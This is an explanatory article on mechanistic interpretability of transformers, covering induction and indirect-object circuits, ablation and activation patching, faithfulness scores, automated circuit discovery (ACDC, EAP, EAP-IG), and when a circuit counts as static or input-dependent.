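# Static and input-dependent computation in transformer circuits, and how to test for it

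## What does a reader need to know about transformers and circuits?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, and the same weights then process every prompt. However, the parts of the network that affect the output may differ between prompts. Some parts may matter a lot when the text repeats a name and not at all when it contains a sum, and a hard question may use more of the network than an easy one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, test such claims mostly by overwriting some of the network's internal values during a run and measuring how the output changes.

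### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token of the prompt into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors go through a stack of layers. In a decoder transformer, the type that generates text, the calculation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

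No layer replaces the vector at a position. Each layer computes an update and adds it, so at every stage the vector is a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

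where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the layer's block of attention heads, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is its multi-layer perceptron, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention update is in but the MLP update is not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this additive structure. An update stays in the stream unless a later layer actively cancels it, so a late layer can read directly what a much earlier one wrote (the product of the two layers' weight matrices, a "virtual weight", describes how far it does so).

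Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head has four weight matrices. Its query matrix turns the residual stream at the current position $t$ into a query vector $q_t$, and its key matrix turns the stream at every available position $s$ into a key vector $k_s$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position:

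$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The value matrix meanwhile extracts a value vector from each position. The head averages these value vectors, using the weights $A_{t,s}$, and its output matrix writes the result into the stream at $t$. So queries and keys settle where a head reads, while values and outputs settle what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues show how separable these are with a thought experiment: record every attention pattern in one run, then run the network again with the patterns frozen at their recorded values. In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the output is now a linear function of the tokens.

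The MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each maps the stream vector $h$ to a much wider hidden vector, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and maps the result back to the original width: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries of the hidden vector are the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector and its output weights as a vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

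After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much any single head added to the logit of "Rome". Strictly, this holds only for a fixed input, because normalisation rescales the stream by a factor that varies with the input. A bigger problem is that a head's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later components that read its output.

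### Circuits

To keep track of those indirect effects, researchers treat the network as a graph. The heads and MLP layers are its nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph: a selection of nodes and edges that, so the claim goes, carries out a particular behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as $C = (N_C, E_C)$ inside the full graph $G = (N, E)$. They also note that the behaviour has no formal specification of its own, only a dataset of prompts that researchers choose to represent it. Nodes can be finer than whole heads, down to single neurons, and algorithms now do much of the searching. (Elhage and colleagues also speak of the "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head, meaning products of its weight matrices. That is a different use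 of the word.)

The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose token A appeared earlier in the text, immediately followed by token B, and the text now ends in A again. The circuit makes B more likely as the next token, which requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so at the position of B it copies information about A into the residual stream. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second A, and its keys from the copied information about preceding tokens. The query matches the key at the position of B, so the head attends there, and its value and output matrices raise the logit of B.

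The important edge runs from the output of the previous-token head to the *key* input of the induction head. One layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attend to the first token of the text and do almost nothing.

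The rule does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random string of tokens repeated three times, so statistics about ordinary text could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this behaviour to define induction heads. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the definition covers only the head's behaviour, meeting it does not show that the model's predictions depend on the head.

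### Ablation

The blunt way to find out is to disable the head and see what the model can no longer do. Ablation overwrites a component's output during a run, and three replacements are common. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. Since the component really does produce this value, the rest of the network is less likely to end up in a state that no actual text would cause.

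Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on 34 transformers. They had strong causal evidence that, in small attention-only models, induction heads account for most in-context learning (the way predictions improve as the text gets longer), but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later work has extended the causal evidence somewhat. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zero-ablating every induction head brought models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on synthetic token sequences, while ablating equally many random other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

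Experiments can also target the upstream half of the circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, a small open model, reduced its accuracy on a synthetic induction test to zero, as did removing nine from OLMo 1B. The two-step account predicts a drop, and removing matched random heads caused none. But accuracy started at only 4.05% in Pythia and 1.00% in OLMo, so it had little room to fall.

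Even when ablating one component has a large effect on a behavior, other components can contribute to it. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head of Pythia-70m lowered a copying score by 1.41 points, and ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

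### Activation patching

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective because it compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the other prompt with a chosen activation overwritten by the saved one, and measures how far the output moves between "Rome" and "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. The method does not pick out components that only register that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, because they behave the same on both prompts.

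For example, we can test the induction circuit with a clean prompt, "A B … C D … A", which should be continued with B, and a corrupted prompt, "C B … A D … A", which should be continued with D. Suppose we copy the previous-token head's outputs at the positions of B and D from the clean run into the corrupted run. The residual stream at B again records that A came before, so the induction head attends to B and the prediction switches from D to B. Restoring this one head's output was therefore *sufficient* to bring back the clean behaviour. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one instead makes the model predict D, so the head's clean output was also *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first kind of patching denoising and the second noising.

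Sufficiency in this test does not mean that a component performs the task alone. Restoring the induction head's output at the last position would work just as well, because that output already includes the result of the clean run's previous-token step. Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. The last token is A in both, so patching its embedding changes nothing, even though the circuit could not work without it.

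Noising and denoising can also give different results. If a component needs input from both of two earlier heads, breaking either head ruins the result, but restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted, so only noising finds them both. If either head would do on its own, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one is enough to recover the result, so only denoising finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case of this sort in real models, where backup heads take over when a main head is disabled. The backup heads make up for perhaps 70% of the loss, so the main head looks less important than it is.

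Path patching applies the same idea to edges. It feeds the replaced activation to a single later component, while all the others receive the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to prompts not used in the search.

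### Scoring a whole circuit

To judge a complete circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. The usual score is faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define in the same way as Rai and colleagues:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. $m(G)$ is its value in the full model, $m(C)$ is its value with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every component ablated. When the ablation takes its values from the corrupted prompt, this empty circuit behaves as the full model does on that prompt, so $m(\varnothing)$ is normally negative.

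Say the full model favours B over D by 3 logits, the empty circuit favours D by 2, and the circuit on its own favours B by 2. Then

$$f = \frac{2 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

The corrupted run scores 0 on this scale, so a circuit that favors neither B nor D, with $m(C) = 0$, would still score 0.4.

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some heads consistently push against the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model. With $m(C) = 3.5$, for example, the score is 1.1. The score is negative if a circuit favours the wrong answer more than the empty circuit does, so $m(C) = -3$ gives −0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may look like a complete recovery. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both taken over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards circuits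 that perform well, and the other penalises distance from $f = 1$ in either direction.

Barez and colleagues add that the ratio can take extreme values when its denominator is close to zero, which happens when the two prompts hardly differ in their effect on the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often changed the scores significantly. A faithfulness of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts and what type of ablation were used.

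### The arithmetic itself

All of these experiments test which of the network's calculations matter for the output, not how many the computer carries out. A dense transformer, which uses all its weights on every token, performs the same operations for any two prompts of equal length. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, are not dense in this sense.) The sum that Ferrando and colleagues write out for the logits includes every head and every MLP in every layer, whatever the tokens are. GPT-3, for example, runs all 96 of its layers on a prompt that repeats one word, just as it does on an equally long passage of number theory. Longer prompts take more computation, since each head computes an attention weight for every position it could read from. Even when a head gives a position almost no weight, it still computes that weight and multiplies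 the value vector by it.

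## What does it mean to call a mechanism static or input-dependent?

Researchers use the word "dynamic" to make at least four different claims, and one of them, that activations depend on the input, is true of every transformer. If one prompt repeats a name and another of equal length contains a sum, heads will attend to different positions and neurons will take different values, even if the same heads and neurons produce the output on both prompts. This variation is expected, because a network whose activations ignored the input couldn't use it to predict anything.

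Input-dependent selection is a stronger claim. It means that the output depends on different components for different prompts, such as one group of heads for the name and another for the sum. The two groups may well be the same size. Input-dependent resource use means that the amount of computation the output depends on changes with some property of the input, as it would if longer sums needed more layers. This can happen even when the components stay the same. For example, a model that applies one block of layers in a loop could rely on four passes for a short sum and eight for a long one. Finally, the executed compute may vary, meaning that the hardware performs different operations for different inputs. This happens in mixture-of-experts models, but not in dense transformers when the prompts are the same length.

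No paper divides the subject in exactly this way, and readers can rarely tell from the word "dynamic" alone which claim an author is making. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) makes a claim about selection. It reports that the set of heads that pick out information from the context changes while the model generates text. Rai and colleagues also make a claim about selection, but between groups of inputs. They argue that variants of one task, such as sentences with two people or three, can rely on different mechanisms. For Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, the set of connections between heads should be dynamic. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, use the word for something that happens in every transformer on every prompt.

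### The smallest set that preserves the output

Selection and resource use are both claims about used compute, so they need a definition of what a model uses on a single input. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $M_C(x)$ its output when a researcher ablates everything outside a set of components $C$. Choose a distance $D$ between outputs and a tolerance $\tau$. Then $U(x)$ is a smallest set $C$ for which

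$$D\big(M_C(x),\, M(x)\big) \le \tau.$$

A mechanism is static over a range of inputs if one set can serve as $U(x)$ for all of them. If no single set can, the mechanism shows selection. It shows resource use if the amount of resources $U(x)$ uses, such as the number of layers or token positions, varies with a measured property $d(x)$ of the input, such as the number of digits in a sum.

The definition requires the "smallest" set because the whole model reproduces its own output on every input, so without that condition every mechanism would count as static. But a smallest set is hard to find. Removing components one at a time until no more can be removed may not find it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a circuit with three components, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which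 is faithful by itself. This could happen if $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancelled each other out, so that removing only one left the other uncorrected. The paper calls the three-component circuit "locally minimal" and a circuit with the fewest components possible "cardinally minimal". $U(x)$ is cardinally minimal. A model with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ subsets of heads, which is too many to search exhaustively, so the circuits that researchers report are approximations.

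There may also be several smallest sets that work for an input. If either of two heads is enough, picking one head for one input and the other for the next doesn't show that the mechanism depends on the input. A mechanism therefore counts as static if at least one set works for every input.

The tolerance can change the verdict too. Suppose heads P, Q and R push a model towards the right answer, and their contributions simply add up:

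| | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Input 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The same mechanism looks input-dependent at a moderate tolerance but static at a looser or stricter one. If the circuit must come within 0.5 logits of the total, $U$ is {P, Q} on input 1 and {P, R} on input 2, which is selection. With a tolerance of 1.5 logits, P alone is enough on both inputs, and with a tolerance of 0.1 logits, both inputs need all three heads.

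How finely researchers divide the network into components probably matters even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much the circuits for different inputs to the same task reuse the same components. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6% under one scoring method and 78.4% under another. When they were single neurons, it fell to 3.9% and 4.5%. The neuron-level circuits scored higher on causal necessity than the coarser ones, so the neurons in them were not just noise. The same models on the same tasks can therefore look close to static or almost entirely input-dependent, depending on the components chosen, and a claim of either kind is incomplete without specifying them.

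The same components may also matter across inputs but do different things. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility and tests it by keeping the facts of a graph fixed, changing the task, and checking whether the same components now respond to different facts and affect later components differently. $U(x)$ would not show this change, because it records only which components matter.

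### Virtual weights

The definitions so far describe a circuit as a set of parts. The connections between those parts must be considered separately, because the weights that link two heads in a transformer are fixed after training.

Suppose an earlier head $i$ produces an output vector $o_i$ with $d$ entries. Its output matrix $W^O_i$ maps this vector into the residual stream, and an input matrix $W^s_j$ of a later head (for its query, key or value) maps the stream back down to $d$ entries. Leaving normalisation aside, the later head therefore receives $o_i W^O_i W^s_j$ directly from the earlier one. The product

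$$\bar C_{ij} = W^O_i W^s_j$$

is the virtual weight between them. It is zero if the earlier head writes only to directions of the stream that the later head does not read.

Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily avoid each other in this way, since each often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream. But at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Components therefore have to share directions, and some virtual weights will be large merely because of the sharing.

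*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer in which the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. A large virtual weight therefore shows that one component could influence another, but ablation or patching is needed to test whether it does so on a given input.

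### Why a transformer can silence heads but not rewire them

Xiao and colleagues used virtual weights to work out how far a standard transformer can change its wiring from one token to the next. They call the output of a head a writer and each of its three inputs (query, key and value) a reader. At a given token, reader $j$ receives

$$u_j = \sum_i o_i\, c_{ij}\, \bar C_{ij}$$

from the earlier writers. The virtual weights $\bar C_{ij}$ are fixed, and the numbers $c_{ij}$ work like volume controls that may change with the token. An architecture that could set every $c_{ij}$ separately could connect any writers to any readers. The result is that a standard transformer cannot do this.

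The only thing that stands between the stream and a reader is normalisation, which does depend on the input. However, it rescales the whole stream vector by a single number, so it multiplies every writer's contribution by the same factor $\lambda$. (Its remaining operations on those contributions are fixed linear maps, which we can fold into the virtual weights.)

Whole heads can also fall silent. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a "sink" token, often the first one in the text, outputs almost nothing. Its writer then contributes nothing, and its readers might as well be disconnected, because whatever they receive has no effect. Let $g_i = \lambda$ if writer $i$ belongs to a head that is on and 0 if the head is off, and let $g'_j$ be 1 or 0 in the same way for reader $j$. Nothing else in this account depends on the input, which leaves

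$$c_{ij} = g_i\, g'_j.$$

Every row of the matrix $c$ is thus a multiple of the same vector, so the rank of $c$ is at most one. Xiao and colleagues call this rank the wiring rank and an architecture of this form node-gated. Every writer that is on reaches every reader that is on, unless the virtual weight between them is zero.

Two writers and two readers are enough to show the problem. Suppose that at some token, reader 1 should receive only writer 1, and reader 2 only writer 2. The matrix on the left would do it, but it has rank two. A node-gated model with everything on (and $\lambda = 1$) gets the matrix on the right:

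$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaling each writer and each reader separately cannot remove the two unwanted connections while keeping the two wanted ones. For $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ to be non-zero, $g_1$, $g'_1$, $g_2$ and $g'_2$ must all be non-zero, so $c_{12} = g_1 g'_2$ and $c_{21} = g_2 g'_1$ are non-zero too. Suppose writer 1 outputs 5, writer 2 outputs 3, and every virtual weight is 1. Reader 1 should receive 5 and reader 2 should receive 3, but with everything switched on, both receive 8. Switching writer 2 off gives reader 1 the correct 5, but reader 2 then receives 5 instead of 3.

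Training could instead set the two unwanted virtual weights to zero. That solves the problem at this token, but it also removes the connection from writer 1 to reader 2 at any later token where it is needed.

A transformer can get around this with spare heads. In the example, two heads could replace each reader, one wired only to writer 1 and the other only to writer 2, and the model would switch on whichever is needed. But if every reader in a layer must be able to pick any earlier writer independently of the other readers, Xiao and colleagues prove that the number of heads per reader has to grow in proportion to the number of writers. Their proof covers layers up to $9n - 6$ in a model with $n$ heads per layer, or the first 282 layers if there are 32 heads.

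Using spare heads is a form of input-dependent selection, so node gating does not make circuits static. $U(x)$ can change from token to token while every virtual weight stays fixed. However, the model cannot switch a single connection on or off while the heads at both ends stay on.

I would not conclude much more than that from the result. It covers only wiring within one token, so it does not rule out attention moving information between tokens depending on the input. Sinks silence heads only approximately, so "off" means "below some threshold". The definition also counts two heads as connected whenever $c_{ij}\bar C_{ij}$ is non-zero, whatever the writer outputs. But the matrix $\bar C_{ij}$ may send some output vectors $o_i$ to zero and not others. A head could therefore, in principle, write one kind of content that only reader 1 can read and another that only reader 2 can read, with no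 change in wiring.

The analysis leaves out the MLPs, too, and an MLP between writer and reader can act as a switch. Let $z$ be one entry of a writer's output, no larger than $\Lambda$ in size, and let $p$ be 1 if the connection should be open and 0 if not. With the non-linear function $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z - \Lambda(1-p)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-z - \Lambda(1-p)\big)$$

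equals $z$ when $p = 1$ and 0 when $p = 0$. Xiao and colleagues describe this construction themselves. Building it for every pair of writer and reader would take $n$ times as many parameters as all the preceding layers have, but they do not prove that no cheaper method exists.

Lastly, the paper is a preprint, and its authors propose a rival architecture, LoomFormer, in which each head chooses at every token which earlier heads to read from. This is a reason to want independent evidence that the unwanted connections do much harm in trained transformers, though it is not an objection to the proof.

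### Fixed wiring, changing positions

In the induction circuit, the virtual weight between the previous-token head's output and the induction head's key input is the same for every text, but where the induction head attends depends on the text. On the sequence "A B C D A", it attends from the last token to position 2. On "C D A B A", it attends from the last token to position 4. It predicts B both times, using the same two heads and the same connection, and only the attention weights differ.

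$U(x)$ is the same on both sequences if the components are heads, which makes the circuit static, but it differs if the components are heads *at particular positions*. Both descriptions are correct, but calling the circuit "dynamic" because of the second would only restate that attention depends on the input.

Whether a circuit is static also depends on the range of inputs considered. When an induction head has nothing to copy, it often just attends to the first token, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also reports. The head would then probably drop out of $U(x)$, so the circuit may be static over texts that end in a repeated token but not over text in general.

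### Static and dynamic transforming concepts

Giunti and Garavaglia draw the line between static and dynamic differently. They describe inference as a series of parameterised transformations of token vectors, which they call "transforming concepts". A transforming concept is static if training fixed its parameters and dynamic if the model computes them from the prompt. For example, a head's key weight matrix is static, but the keys it produces are dynamic parameters. They act on the queries as a weight matrix would, since multiplying a query by the matrix of keys gives the attention scores. The values act on the attention weights in the same way. Giunti and Garavaglia also count the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream as dynamic parameters.

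*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), by the same two authors, argues that this makes the transformer a new principle of inference and not just a bigger neural network. It concedes that earlier designs, such as hypernetworks and fast-weight systems, already used one part of a network to produce weights for another.

Their account comes with a count. A prompt of $n$ tokens generates

$$D(n) = N\,[\,h(d_k + d_v) + 2d_{\text{model}}\,]\;n$$

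dynamic parameters, where $N$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of heads per layer, $d_k$ and $d_v$ the lengths of the key and value vectors, and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the stream. For GPT-3 this comes to 4,718,592 per token. A 200-token prompt generates about 944 million, or 0.54% of the model's roughly 175 billion static parameters, and a prompt that fills the 2,048-token context generates 5.53%.

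These numbers depend only on the length of the prompt, so an easy 200-token question and a hard one generate the same number of dynamic parameters. Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that the ratio does not measure causal importance. What counts as a parameter also depends partly on how the network is described. In GPT-3, half of the total comes from the vectors added to the stream, but addition is symmetric, so either vector in a sum could be called the parameter and the other the input.

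As an illustration, they cite a Turing test in which participants recruited online judged GPT-4.5 to be human 75.5% of the time when its instructions included a detailed persona, and 42.1% when they did not. They suggest that their framework could help explain this result, but do not present it as a test of the framework. The result could not test selection or resource use either, because a fixed set of components could also behave differently under different instructions.

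## How do researchers test for one circuit that serves every input?

Most published circuits come from a search over a whole dataset. Researchers choose a task, write clean prompts that call for it and corrupted prompts that don't, and measure how much each edge matters on each pair. They average the measurements, keep the edges with the highest averages, and check whether the circuit is faithful, preferably on held-out prompts. This method produces one circuit for the task, but it doesn't show whether the circuit is static, meaning that every prompt relies on it.

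### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-studied case is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, here "Mary". The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

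They worked backwards from the logits with path patching and found 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repeat by a second route. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this record and alter the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John", attend to "Mary" instead, and copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers mostly start copying when the regular ones are disabled.

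Wang and colleagues tested this circuit against three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they replace every head outside $C$ with its mean output on the corrupted prompts, and let $M$ be the full model.

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads $K$, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit.
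- **Minimality** requires every head $v$ to matter. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone from the circuit, removing $v$ as well changes $F$ noticeably.

The second criterion requires a circuit to include the model's redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit containing only one of them is faithful, but if that one is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other. In GPT-2 small, knocking out all the name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

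The circuit passed the completeness test for random choices of $K$ and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the worst $K$ found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. In the minimality test, every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. Testing only faithfulness would have been misleading, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model.

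All three criteria use $F$, an average over prompts. The faithfulness score compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$, so errors on individual prompts can cancel. If the circuit's logit difference were 2 higher than the model's on half the prompts and 2 lower on the other half, $F(C)$ would equal $F(M)$ and the score would be perfect.

The templates also limit what the result covers. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their circuit analysis doesn't cover this case because neither the clean nor the corrupted prompts repeat the indirect object.

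### Automating the search

Finding the 26 heads took a great deal of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the full graph $G$ and works from the output back towards the input, trying to remove one edge at a time. Let $H$ be the graph that remains so far. To test an edge $e$, ACDC replaces its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and removes it for good if

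$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the dataset. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value leaves a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task called Greater-Than, where a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier work had found all 68 by hand. But the results depend on the settings. In one experiment, visiting the edges in a different order changed the circuit. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them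 with zeros. It also tends to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, such as the negative name movers.

ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Suppose an edge runs from component $u$ to component $v$, and $u$ outputs $z_u$ on the clean prompt $x$ and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. The estimated change in the loss $L$ (for example, the negative logit difference) is

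$$s_{uv}(x) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to $v$ changes. The formula multiplies this rate by the change that patching would make to that input. Syed and colleagues average the absolute value of the score over all prompt pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, but often it doesn't. Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores correlated only weakly with the effects of actual patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) when a small model completed Python documentation. EAP still recovered the circuits that researchers had found by hand better overall than ACDC did.

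The estimate fails badly when the loss is flat around the clean prompt. Say the loss is $\max(0, 1 - z)$, with a clean activation of 3 and a corrupted one of 0. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, $x$ and $x'$:

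$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

With their value of $m = 5$, and assuming that the activation also moves in a straight line, we evaluate the example's gradients at $z = 0.6$, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The first gradient is $-1$ and the rest are zero, so the average is $-0.2$ and the score is $-3 \times (-0.2) = 0.6$. The true effect is 1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

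On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from actual patching passed 0.8.

### Averages over different mechanisms

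These methods return a single circuit whether or not the prompts share one. Imagine a task whose prompts fall into two equally large groups, and suppose that patching an edge lowers the logit difference by the following amounts:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Edge 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Edge 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Edge 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A search that keeps every edge with an average above 1 returns edges 1, 2 and 3. Only edge 3 matters to both groups, and edges 1 and 2 never work together, but the result makes all three look like equally important parts of one circuit.

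The scores on individual prompts reveal the mistake, because edge 3 scores 1.5 on every prompt, while edges 1 and 2 score either 3 or 0. A faithfulness test would not detect it, even prompt by prompt. If the edges' effects are additive, the circuit keeps 4.5 of the 4.7 logits on every prompt in either group, because it always includes the edge used on that prompt. A minimality test that averages over prompts would not detect it either, since removing edge 1 lowers the average by a third.

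Unequal group sizes cause a different error. If group B makes up only 2% of the prompts, edge 2's average is 0.06 and the search drops the edge. The remaining circuit keeps 96% of the logit difference on group A and 32% on group B, but the overall average is still 94%. ACDC has the same weakness, because it compares an average with its threshold. A researcher could even mix prompts from two different tasks and still get one circuit back.

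Averaging signed scores can also completely hide an edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the rest. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Syed and colleagues do, prevents this but does not fix the problem in the table. Scoring circuits at many sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do in the MIB benchmark, does not fix it either, as long as each score pools all the prompts.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between examples directly, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights instead of corrupted prompts. For the attention heads of one layer, or its MLP matrices, the method scales each example's gradient to length 1, averages these vectors, and takes the length of the average. This length is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and about 0.71 if half of them point in one direction and half at right angles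 to it.

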